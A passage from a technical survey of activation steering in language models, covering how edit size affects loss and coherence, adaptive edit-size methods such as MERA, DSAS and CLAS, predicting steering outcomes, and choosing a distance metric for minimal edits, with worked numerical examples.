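- Each context has its own hidden state, which training can place anywhere, and a single matrix turns that state into logits. There are no later layers.
- Training is perfect, so the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

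They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

In this model, the effect of steering on a token z depends on one number, M(z). This is the token's average log-probability in the contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability in the contexts without it. M(z) is positive only for tokens of the target concept. Since the logits are linear in the hidden state, adding αv raises the logit of z by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. The new probability is therefore

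p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words. A gloomy context gives them the probabilities in the first row of the table, and a joyful context gives them the probabilities in the row for α = 1. The difference between the two hidden states is v, so shifting the gloomy state with α = 1 produces the joyful context's predictions.

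| α | "happy" | "glad" | "sad" | "grim" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

As α grows, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, although it belongs to the target concept. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the probability-weighted average M. That average rises with α because tokens with a high M become more likely. It eventually exceeds the M of "happy" (1.8) but never that of "glad" (3.0). Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability has exactly one such peak, except that tokens with the highest M keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at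 a smaller α than those inside it.

The total probability of the target concept never falls as α increases. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If that rate were constant, the total would follow an exact sigmoid, and since it varies, the curve is a stretched one. The probability of any other concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M goes to zero at very large α. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe such concepts as returning to their unsteered probability, but the limit in their theorem is zero.)

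Steering can succeed by one measure while the text gets worse. Between α = 1 and α = 4, the probability of a joyful word rises from 0.90 to nearly 1, but the model goes from choosing between two joyful words to almost always using the same one.

### Why the loss grows with the square of the edit size

The same model gives a formula for the increase in cross-entropy, or loss, when α is small:

increase in loss ≈ ½Vα²

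V is the variance of M(z) over the tokens the model might predict in a given context, averaged over contexts. It is large if the shift strongly favours some plausible next tokens over others.

The proof depends on how fast the loss changes as α grows. This rate equals the average of M under the edited predictions minus its average in the data. At α = 0, a perfectly trained model's predictions match the data, so the rate is zero and the loss curve is flat. As α increases, the average under the edited predictions rises at a rate equal to the variance of M, and the curve bends upwards. A shift in the opposite direction also raises the loss, so the curve is U-shaped around zero.

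For state A in the running example, the edit size is 0.4 for boundary projection, 0.8 for reflection and 0.989 for a confidence target of 0.95. If the law holds over this range, reflection does (0.8/0.4)² = 4 times as much damage to other outputs as boundary projection, and the confidence target does 6.1 times as much. For state B, the same confidence target requires an edit of 1.789, compared with 1.2 for boundary projection, and does only 2.2 times as much damage. The target adds the same length to both edits, but that length is smaller relative to B's longer boundary projection. These ratios apply the theorem beyond its proof, which covers one shift applied to every context, not edits of different sizes to individual states.

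The law is only local. In the four-word example V is 1.68, and the approximation soon becomes poor.

| α | Exact increase in loss | ½Vα² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 34 | 54 |

The law also holds only for a well-trained model. If a model gives joyful words too little probability on average, a small shift towards joy lowers its loss. Even for a perfect model, the law holds only on average. On a single text, the loss usually falls at first if the shift makes the words that come next more likely, and rises otherwise. These slopes cancel only over the whole distribution. So the theorem doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who made a model more truthful on one set of questions with a very large shift. The KL divergence that Sadeghi and Becker use has fewer restrictions because it measures how far the edited model's predictions are from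 its unedited ones. It therefore has its minimum at an edit of zero and starts out flat, however badly the model was trained.

Published perplexities allow a rough check. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured perplexity on Wikipedia text while steering a model against deception at 14 layers. The table shows two directions for the same kind of deception, one derived from the prompt's last token and the other from the response tokens.

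| Strength | Perplexity, direction from the prompt | Perplexity, direction from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.23 | 7.99 |
| 1 | 7.28 | 48.17 |
| 1.5 | 13.85 | 276 |

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of these numbers. If it grew quadratically with edit strength, the step from 1 to 1.5 would add 1.67 times as much cross-entropy as the step from 0.5 to 1. It added 1.9 times as much for the direction from the prompt, but only about the same amount for the direction from the response. A quadratic curve therefore fits the first direction fairly well but not the second, whose damage was already very large at a strength of 1.

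Damage also depends heavily on the direction of the edit. At the same strengths, random vectors left perplexity near its baseline, while the response direction did the most damage and steered less effectively than the prompt direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small change in direction can matter. It identifies the directions in which a model's loss on a desired first token curves most sharply, and removes them from difference-of-means vectors. This shortened the vectors by less than 3 per cent but typically reduced the curvature along the vectors by a factor of four. The edited vectors also steered generated text better in all 25 conditions tested. The loss measures the desired behaviour rather than general damage, but the result is a reason not to assume that edits of equal length are equally disruptive.

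### When the added vector drowns out the prompt

The loss keeps rising with α in the simplified model but levels off in a transformer, because transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each main computation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this rescaling to derive the limit. The final hidden state is the sum of the original state h, the shift αv, and whatever the later layers add. The later layers receive only rescaled inputs, so their contribution stays bounded as α grows. The final rescaling divides the sum by its length, which shrinks the contributions of h and the later layers towards zero. In the limit, the logits depend only on the direction of v and the output matrix, so the model makes the same predictions for every prompt.

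To see how quickly this happens, ignore the later layers and suppose that v is perpendicular to h. If the shift is as long as h, rescaling leaves h with a length of 0.71 in a vector of length 1. If it is ten times as long, 0.10 remains, and if it is a hundred times as long, 0.01. The loss stops rising because there is no information from the prompt left to lose. A flat stretch at large α is therefore no sign that the model tolerates the edit. (Edits that keep the length of the state fixed, discussed below, change this arithmetic.)

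### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models from the GPT, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. They measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. At every steering strength, they also sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept appeared.

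The results matched the predictions about the loss most closely. In all the models, the loss was U-shaped near zero and level at large steering strengths α. For the concept "evil", accuracy on MMLU also declined as α increased. Across models, the probabilities of single tokens rose and then fell, and at large α a few words dominated, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Steering at early layers more often promoted words unrelated to the concept.

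The sigmoid held in most cases, but less consistently. Curves for difficult concepts such as lying were less clean than those for joy, and results from early layers and from Llama 2 were more erratic. Sometimes the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, which led to meaningless output instead of more of the concept.

Some departures came from how the judge scored the text. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of this false peak. Under the original prompt, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the concept curves don't measure the quality of the text.

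From these results, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α in two steps:

1. Find the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, for example by concentrating its probability on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt, and rule out anything higher.
2. Within the remaining range, choose the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the damage within a set budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

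If the concept's presence keeps rising with α, as the theory predicts, the second step always gives the largest strength within the budget. The answer then depends on the budget, which the theory doesn't provide. The quadratic law can still shorten the search for that strength. If a strength of 1 raises the loss by 0.01 and the budget is 0.04, a strength of 2 is a reasonable next trial.

### Coherence, edit distance and success

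Bhalla and colleagues measured damage to the generated text by having Llama 3.1 8B score each output for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. To check the scores, they had people rate 100 outputs from each of the four models without knowing how the outputs were produced. The correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 small to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B. Scores also fell as a grammar checker found more errors, with correlations from −0.78 to −0.96.

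They then plotted coherence against the normalised distance between the original and edited states. Even the smallest edits significantly reduced coherence for the logit lens and the tuned lens (a version of the logit lens with an extra learned transformation). Coherence declined less for probes and steering vectors.

Plotting coherence against success rate reversed the order. With logit lens and tuned lens edits, about 50 and 60 per cent of outputs mentioned the intended topic, and average coherence stayed within one point of the unedited models'. Probes and steering vectors offered a worse trade-off. A comparison at equal edit length would have favoured them because their edits did less damage per unit of length, but they needed much longer edits to succeed and so did more damage per success.

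Bhalla and colleagues also print individual outputs from Gemma 2 2B for the topic "yoga", with the distance and coherence score of each.

| Method | Successful example: distance | Coherence | Strongest edit: distance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.6 | 7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Steering vector | 0.6 | 5 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Probe | 0.7 | 5 | 1.1 | 4 |

With the logit lens, increasing the edit by only 0.1 turned a sensible sentence about a holiday in Costa Rica into endless repetition of "yoga". The steering vector's strongest edit produced a sentence that kept repeating "initially", yet the judge gave it the same score as a readable one. These are single examples, but they suggest that the judge's scores are more trustworthy as averages than for individual outputs.

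Asking the model to talk about the topic gave better results than any of the edits. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a broader comparison of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models that measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. No method that edits hidden states expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. For methods with an adjustable strength, the intended effect and the side effects generally increased together. On prompts unlike those used to build the edit, the intended effect often held but the side effects got worse, so a strength that looks safe on familiar prompts may not be safe on others.

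### How far an edit acts linearly

Many people who steer models assume that twice the edit has twice the effect. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measures how far this holds. It approximates the next-token loss on a single input by a linear, a quadratic and a cubic term in α. If g, c and k are the first, second and third derivatives of the loss along the direction, the linearity radius is the largest α for which

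|c|α²/2 + |k|α³/6 ≤ τ|g|α

The tolerance τ is 0.5 by default, so within the radius the two correction terms together are at most half the size of the linear term. For example, with g = 2, c = 4 and k = 0, the radius is 0.5.

The author compared the radius given by this formula with the radius measured by editing the states. The tests used eight small models (130 million to 3 billion parameters) from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Pythia and Mamba families, with 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions. Where both values could be determined, their correlation was 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model.

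At the usual strength of α = 1, most edits were outside the measured radius. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, 52 to 100 per cent of inputs failed the linearity test, with a median of 92 per cent. The single small trial edit suggested earlier can therefore give a poor estimate of the flip point.

An edit can fail the test without damaging the text, because its effect can also stop being linear by levelling off or by growing faster than expected in the intended direction. The author used the radius, instead of the standard fixed strength, to set the size of edits meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. At every tolerance tried, the model forgot less and its general ability fell below the required minimum. The standard strength, which had not pushed general ability below the minimum, was 3.1 to 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance.

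In a second test, on steering a chat model's personality, the radius did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred its results to those of the strongest fixed shift tested, for both strength of effect and coherence, on 37 of 45 prompts, but a smaller judge did so on only 21. Using the strongest shift as the baseline was also the choice most likely to favor a shorter edit.

### Small edits that don't flip the prediction

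Damage grows with the square of an edit's length, which is a good reason to avoid unnecessary length. For state A, lengthening the edit from 0.4 to 0.8 adds three times as much loss as the first 0.4 did. Longer edits are also more likely to produce unusual states, as Laguna and colleagues found when they gave the probe's loss more weight. But halving an edit that already does negligible damage reduces the loss very little, because the curve is almost flat near zero.

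An edit that is too small may be useless. With the downstream margin used above, A's prediction flips from "is" to "are" at 0.833. Boundary projection and reflection both stop short of that, so they cause some damage without changing the answer. By the quadratic law, an edit of 0.833 causes 4.3 times as much damage as boundary projection, but only slightly more than reflection. Continuing to 0.989 causes another 41 per cent more damage and does not change the answer further, although it provides some protection if the estimate of the flip point is wrong.

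Shortening an edit is worthwhile only down to the size at which the prediction flips. Finding that size requires measuring the flip rate and the side effects at the same series of edit sizes, then comparing methods at equal flip rates. If the text is already incoherent when predictions begin to flip, changing the direction or layer is a better remedy than shortening the edit.

The usable range also has to be measured for each model. When *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered models towards using analogies, Gemma 2 models performed best at a strength of 1 and collapsed at 1.5 and above, while Qwen 2.5 models were still improving at 2.

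## Should the size of the edit depend on the input?

State A's prediction flips at an edit size of 0.833 and state B's at 1.342, so a fixed shift long enough for B moves A further than necessary. Boundary projection and confidence targets use each state's probe score to make shorter edits near the boundary and longer ones far from it. A fixed shift ignores the score, so it is simpler, and it is safer for inputs whose score is misleading. A fixed shift also preserves the differences between states along w, which a confidence target removes. Whether to adapt the edit size depends on how well the probe score predicts the size each input needs.

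### What adapting saves in the running example

In the table, the penalty for an edit is its squared length, as the quadratic law suggests for small edits. Every rule in the table flips both predictions.

| Rule | Edit size for A | Edit size for B | Total squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input's own flip point, if known | 0.833 | 1.342 | 2.49 |
| Smallest sufficient fixed shift | 1.342 | 1.342 | 3.60 |
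| Confidence target of 0.9 | 0.839 | 1.639 | 3.39 |
| Confidence target of 0.95 | 0.989 | 1.789 | 4.18 |

If the flip points were known, moving each state only that far would reduce the total squared distance moved by 31 per cent compared with the fixed shift. A target of 0.9 reduces it by only 6 per cent, and a target of 0.95 increases it by 16 per cent. Only targets between about 0.897 and 0.917 flip both predictions with a smaller total than the fixed shift. This range is narrow because B starts 0.8 further from the probe boundary than A but needs to move only 0.51 further to flip.

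The model already predicts "are" for state C, but the fixed shift still moves it by 1.342, which brings the total to 5.40. A one-sided confidence target leaves C alone, so with C included, any target from 0.897 to about 0.98 gives a smaller total than the fixed shift. But this reduction comes from deciding whether to edit, which requires only the sign of the score. A fixed shift applied only to states with negative scores would also skip C, and its total would be 3.60.

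An input's flip point is its distance from the probe boundary plus the gap between that boundary and the model's own. A confidence target adds the same margin to every distance, so the margin has to cover the largest gap, while a fixed shift has to cover the largest flip point. Adapting the edit size to the input therefore tends to help when the gaps vary less than the flip points do. If the probe's score were unrelated to the flip points, adapting would only make the edit sizes vary at random, which raises their mean square for a given average size. Liu's medical questions come close to this case, since the probe's confidence had almost no correlation with the effect of steering.

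### MERA: a threshold on the model's estimated error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, base the size of the edit on how likely the model is to be wrong. Their method is called MERA, short for Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention. It defines the error on a question as 1 minus the probability that the model gives the correct answer. At each layer, a linear probe without a bias term estimates this error as w·h. MERA then makes the smallest edit v that brings the estimate down to a threshold α:

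v = 0 if w·h ≤ α, and v = ((α − w·h)/‖w‖²) w if w·h > α

This is LiSeCo's one-sided rule with an estimated error in place of a probability. If ‖w‖ is 0.5 and α is 0.3, a state with an estimated error of 0.7 moves 0.8, one at 0.4 moves 0.2, and one at 0.25 does not move. (The paper also gives a compact formula that takes the larger of zero and (α − w·h)/‖w‖², which is zero exactly when an edit is needed. It should take the smaller, as *RAPTOR* does for removing a concept.)

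To choose α, Hedström and colleagues try ten values on labelled questions that they did not use to train the probe. A threshold qualifies only if it raises accuracy by more than

√(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

where K is the number of thresholds tried, N the number of questions and δ the accepted chance of a false result. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over N independent samples is likely to stray from the true average. MERA uses the qualifying threshold with the highest accuracy. If none qualifies, it abstains and leaves the model unedited.

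With K = 10, N = 250 and δ = 0.01, accuracy has to rise by 12.3 percentage points. The guarantee requires twice that margin, because the formula assumes values between 0 and 1, while the change on a single question can be −1, 0 or 1. The experiments may also have used a smaller margin than the formula gives. The paper reports a gain of 2 points for a model that already answered 90 per cent of the sentiment questions correctly and so could not have improved by 12 points.

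Hedström and colleagues tested six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The five tasks were detecting spam messages, answering yes-or-no questions about financial news, classifying the sentiment of financial texts, answering high-school questions from MMLU, and answering professional questions from MMLU. When they read the answer from the model's probabilities right after the prompt, accuracy rose in 16 of the 30 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in 13 and fell by 1 point in the other. The table shows the largest gain on each task, all in instruction-tuned models.

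| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Change in points | Accuracy after | Share of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Qwen | 10.8% | +78 | about 89% | 86.4% |
| Yes or no | Qwen | 32.8% | +36 | about 69% | 67.5% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 7.2% | +65 | about 72% | 55.3% |
| MMLU, high school | Llama | 19.5% | +26 | about 46% | 30.7% |
| MMLU, professional | Qwen | 20.4% | +8 | about 28% | Not reported |

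On the first two tasks, accuracy ended close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, and this was true of other models too. On the yes-or-no questions, the six models started between 33 and 64 per cent and all ended between 66 and 69. Qwen's initial 10.8 per cent on spam suggests that it was giving the rarer answer almost every time. MERA may therefore have mostly replaced one constant answer with another, which a fixed shift could also do. This can't explain the gains on sentiment and high-school questions.

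Some gains also shrank sharply or disappeared when Hedström and colleagues graded the text the model generated. Qwen's improvement on spam fell from 78 points to 8, and its 36-point gain on the yes-or-no questions became a 2-point loss.

The baselines were a prompt that ended with "Think before you answer", a shift along the difference of means, and shifts along the weights of the error probe or of a logistic regression probe. The effects of the logistic regression shift ranged from −78 to +76 points. Abstaining avoided most such losses but also missed gains. On sentiment, for example, the logistic regression shift raised the accuracy of instruction-tuned Llama by 67 points, while MERA left it unchanged.

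Hedström and colleagues also combined MERA's thresholds with the difference of means. On the yes-or-no questions, the base Llama model lost 2 points with a fixed shift along this direction and gained 35 with MERA's thresholds. However, MERA edited every layer, while the fixed shift edited only one. MERA's threshold was also tuned on labelled questions, and the paper describes no such tuning for the strength of the fixed shifts. The results are good evidence for calibrating an edit on the outcome that matters, but they don't show that an adaptive size beats a fixed size tuned with the same care. The researchers also did not test whether MERA preserves the model's other abilities.

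### Deciding whether to edit and deciding how far

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) provide a fairer comparison. They tuned every method to reduce toxicity as much as possible while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 per cent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 per cent. Their own method, DSAS, multiplies an existing edit by a gate between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a logistic regression probe assigns to the unwanted behaviour.

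| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Fixed shift, probe direction | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| Gated shift, probe direction | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Fixed shift, difference of means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Gated shift, difference of means | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

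MERA reduced toxicity by 2 to 3.5 points more than the fixed shift along a probe direction. But a fixed shift along the difference of means did about as well as MERA, so using a better direction helped about as much as adapting the size. Adding the gate helped with both directions, but the gate used extra data, 32 neutral sentences that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

The gate mostly determines whether to edit. In the running example, where the unwanted behaviour would be the absence of the concept, the gate is 0.88 for A, nearly 1 for B and 0.007 for C, so A and B get edits of similar size and C hardly moves. With the strength set just high enough to flip B, the total squared size of the edits is 3.20, less than with a confidence target of 0.9. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured damage on encyclopedia sentences and exam questions, which rarely need detoxifying, so their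 test favours methods that leave such inputs nearly unchanged.

The benefit disappeared when every input called for the edit. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) tested DSAS on eleven tasks, such as getting a model to reason step by step or to program in C++ without being asked. With identical directions, the gated shift did about as well as the fixed one. On Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the gated shift averaged 67.7 per cent accuracy against 65.1 for the fixed shift, and on Llama 3.2 1B it averaged 49.0 against 51.3.

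Hsu and colleagues' own method, CLAS, did much better. It keeps the direction fixed but learns the size as a linear function of the hidden state at each layer, using ten examples of prompts with the desired answers. This raised accuracy to 86.5 per cent on Qwen and from 74.4 to 88.0 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B. When they learned one fixed size per layer from the same examples, accuracy was 54.3 per cent on Qwen and 50.8 per cent on Llama, so the training method doesn't explain the gain.

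It is less clear that CLAS works by finding the right distance. With random directions, it still reached about 72 per cent on Qwen, compared with 32 per cent for a fixed shift. The learned function has thousands of parameters per layer and can probably pass on information from the state that is mostly unrelated to the direction's meaning. The gains also varied by task, averaging 34 points on step-by-step arithmetic, while a fixed shift worked about equally well for changing sentiment or encouraging refusals.

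Neither approach had consistently fewer side effects. Steering Llama 70B towards refusals lowered average accuracy across the eleven tasks by 30 points with CLAS and by 8 with a fixed shift. Steering it towards step-by-step arithmetic lowered the average by 6 points with CLAS and by 14 with a fixed shift. An advantage of CLAS is that it can change the sign of the edit within a single text, which a fixed shift cannot do. Hsu and colleagues used this to make one field of a structured answer negative and another positive.

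Adapting the edit's size to the input can also produce huge edits on inputs unlike the training data. Under a confidence target, the edit grows without limit as the probe score falls, and the score may be meaningless for such inputs. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) guards against this by comparing each prompt's state with a reference set of familiar states. It weakens the edit as the state becomes more unusual, and makes no edit if the state is more unusual than every state in the set. DSAS limits the risk more simply because its gate can only shrink the original edit.

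### Edit size and input length in a chess-playing transformer

The right size may also depend on something easier to measure than a probe score. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, studied a 12-layer transformer trained only on sequences of chess moves. Linear probes could identify the piece on each square from the model's hidden states. For each position in 500 games, the researchers found the piece the model was most likely to move and subtracted the probe's weight vector for that piece and square. If the edit worked, the model would choose a move that was legal with that piece gone.

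The number η sets the edit's length relative to the hidden state after the model's standard rescaling. Rescaling makes all states roughly equal in length, so a given η produces nearly the same edit size for every state. The experiments covered values of η from 0 to 2 and measured the total probability the model assigned to moves that were legal on the altered board. This total is low when the edit is too small, because the model still assigns probability to moving the missing piece, and when the edit is too large, because it disrupts the model's representation of the board.

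The best value fell exponentially with the number of moves x:

η = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

The formula gives 0.56 at x = 1, 0.39 at x = 2 and 0.30 at x = 5, so nearly all the change happens in the opening moves. The first move needed a larger edit, but making the edit too large did little harm. On later moves, a well-chosen value such as 0.3 succeeded 92 per cent of the time, but only a narrow range of values worked. So after the opening, a carefully tuned constant would do almost as well as the formula.

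The experiment used the same kind of probe throughout to find the direction, so it isolates the effect of edit size at each point in the game. But the results are averages over games, so they don't show whether two positions after the same number of moves need different edits. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that each new token adds proportionally less to the hidden state, and that large edits made later in the game overwrite finer detail. They did not test either idea, or whether the pattern holds for ordinary language.

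### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Another approach is to start generating with a given edit and check early whether it is working. For this purpose, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, built a dataset of 1.4 million steered responses covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They used fixed shifts, with 45 strengths along the difference of means and 18 along probe weights. A language model judged whether each response lacked the concept, expressed it coherently or failed to answer the prompt properly.

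Across all strengths, only 11 to 23 per cent of responses were successful, depending on the model and direction. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, but less between prompts. This suggests that tuning one size per concept gives much of the available benefit, even without adapting it to each input.

Their predictor, SteerBoost, works in three steps:

1. Generate the first six tokens with the edit applied.
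2. Run the same tokens through the unedited model, and compare the two sets of hidden states at several tokens and layers.
3. Give these comparisons, the strength and the length of the steering vector to an ensemble of decision trees, which predicts one of the three outcomes.

Fan and colleagues scored the predictions with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. For the difference of means, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.70 on new concepts. It correctly classified 87 to 93 per cent of the edits that broke the output, but misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of successful edits as doing too little.

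Much of this accuracy didn't depend on the hidden states. With only the strength and the vector's length, the predictor still scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts. On Llama, adding the hidden states improved the score by just 0.01. The gain was larger on new concepts, at 0.08 to 0.17.

SteerBoost can also guide the search for a strength. Fan and colleagues ranked all 45 strengths for each input by their predicted chance of success, then tried up to 20 of them until the judge accepted a response. This found a working strength for about 98 per cent of the inputs for which an exhaustive search found one, and generated 11 per cent as many tokens. However, the search succeeds if any of its attempts works, whereas the standard practice of using one strength per concept allows only one attempt. The comparison therefore measures how many tokens a search needs when a judge is available, and doesn't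 show that a single predicted strength per input would beat a fixed one.

The first two generated tokens accounted for more than 75 per cent of the predictor's feature importance for the difference of means, so the outcome often seems to be settled early. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use this by steering only a short span that starts at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, editing even one token often kept much of the intended effect and preserved general abilities better than steering throughout. The trade-off between effect and general abilities was competitive with that of methods that adapt the strength, so applying a fixed shift to fewer tokens is a simple alternative to varying its size.

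## Which distance should the smallest edit minimise?

The edits so far minimise Euclidean length, which treats every direction equally. But in a neural network, a long move in one direction may leave the output unchanged while a short move in another changes it completely. Using a different distance measure usually changes both the direction and the length of the smallest edit.

### The smallest edit for any quadratic distance

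Suppose an edit δ costs δᵀMδ, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero edit a positive cost. If M is the identity matrix, the cost is the squared Euclidean length. To bring the probe score from s to a target τ, the edit must satisfy w·δ = τ − s. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Mδ, is parallel to w. Otherwise, sliding the edited state along the plane of states with score τ would lower the cost. So δ is a multiple of M⁻¹w, and the condition on the score fixes the multiple:

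δ = (τ − s) M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

With M = I, setting τ = 0 gives boundary projection, and setting τ = logit(p*) gives a confidence target. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that also covers matrices that give some directions zero weight. Multiplying M by a constant doesn't change the edit, so only the relative weights of different directions matter.

In the running example, suppose the squared distance gives a change in the first entry of h four times the weight of an equal change in the second. The smallest edit that brings A to the boundary is then (0.08, 0.44) instead of (0.24, 0.32). Its Euclidean length is 0.45 instead of 0.4, but it raises the score of the second probe, u = (1, 0), by only 0.08 instead of 0.24. As the weight on the first entry grows, the edit approaches (0, 0.5), which leaves the second score unchanged. Someone who knows which concepts to protect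 can therefore choose M to limit changes in their scores.

### Measuring distance by how much the states vary

The hidden states themselves suggest one choice of M. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Setting M = Σ⁻¹ gives the Mahalanobis distance, in which a step counts for less where the states vary more. It is equivalent to stretching the space until the states vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening, and then measuring Euclidean distance. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as one possible choice of metric, so similarities between states depend on that choice. The smallest edit becomes

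δ = (τ − s) Σw / (wᵀΣw)

This formula uses Σ but not its inverse, which is convenient because the covariance matrix of 200 states with 4,096 entries has no inverse.

For one standard kind of probe, this edit runs along the difference of means. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that the groups with and without the concept have the same covariance Σ, and sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives

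Σw = μ₁ − μ₀

A mean-difference shift is therefore also the smallest edit, in Mahalanobis distance, that raises the probe score by a given amount. If s is the average score without the concept and τ the average score with it, the formula gives exactly μ₁ − μ₀. Using the covariance of all the states together gives the same edit. For logistic regression the identity holds only approximately, and a penalty on large weights can make the approximation worse.

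Boundary projection and a fixed mean shift differ in the distance they minimise and in whether the edit depends on the state's score. These choices are independent, so one can also move each state along the difference of means until it reaches a target score. Hedström and colleagues did something similar when they combined MERA's thresholds with that direction.

The earlier example of a noise-cancelling probe, w = (1, −1), shows why the choice of distance matters. With noise n, a singular subject has state (−1 + n, n) and score −1, and a plural subject has state (1 + n, n) and score 1. The table shows two ways to raise the singular state's score to 1.

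| Distance minimised | Edit | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, −1) | (n, n − 1) |
| Mahalanobis | (2, 0) | (1 + n, n) |

The Euclidean edit is shorter, but it leaves the first entry halfway between singular and plural and also changes the second. The Mahalanobis edit produces exactly the state of a plural subject with the same noise. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than to the best probe.

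However, the covariance describes only how the states vary across inputs. It doesn't show how strongly a move in each direction affects the output.

### Measuring distance by the change in the model's predictions

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure distance by how much the model's predictions change. Their method, dual steering, looks for the state with the requested probe score whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original ones. It works at the last layer, where the logit of each word y is the dot product of h and an output vector γ_y.

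Let φ(h) be the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model predicts from h. Park and colleagues prove that if a closest state h′ exists, it satisfies

φ(h′) = φ(h) + tw

for some number t. In the space of average output vectors, the edit is therefore a straight line along w. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the KL divergence at h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the probe score constant, and only multiples of w are. In the space of hidden states the path is usually curved, because φ is not a linear function of h.

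The second part of the theorem says that this edit also changes the rest of the predictions as little as possible. It requires two more conditions:

- The probe confidence equals the model's actual probability for the concept at every state, not just at those in the training data.
- The concept is independent of the rest of the prediction. For example, the probability of "mother" is the probability of "female" times the probability of "parent", and changing the gender leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged.

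The KL divergence then splits into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Fixing the probe score fixes the concept part, so minimising the total minimises the other part.

For example, take a vocabulary of three words with output vectors (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are twice the first entry of h, so the probe is w = (2, 0) with no bias. At h = (−2, 0), the probabilities are 0.867 for "father", 0.016 for "mother" and 0.117 for "friend".

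| Where the edit stops | Euclidean edit: length | Probability of "friend" | Dual steering: length | Probability of "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe boundary | 2.00 | 0.333 | 2.40 | 0.117 |
| Confidence of 0.95 | 3.47 | 0.179 | 3.51 | 0.117 |
| Mirror image | 4.00 | 0.117 | 4.00 | 0.117 |

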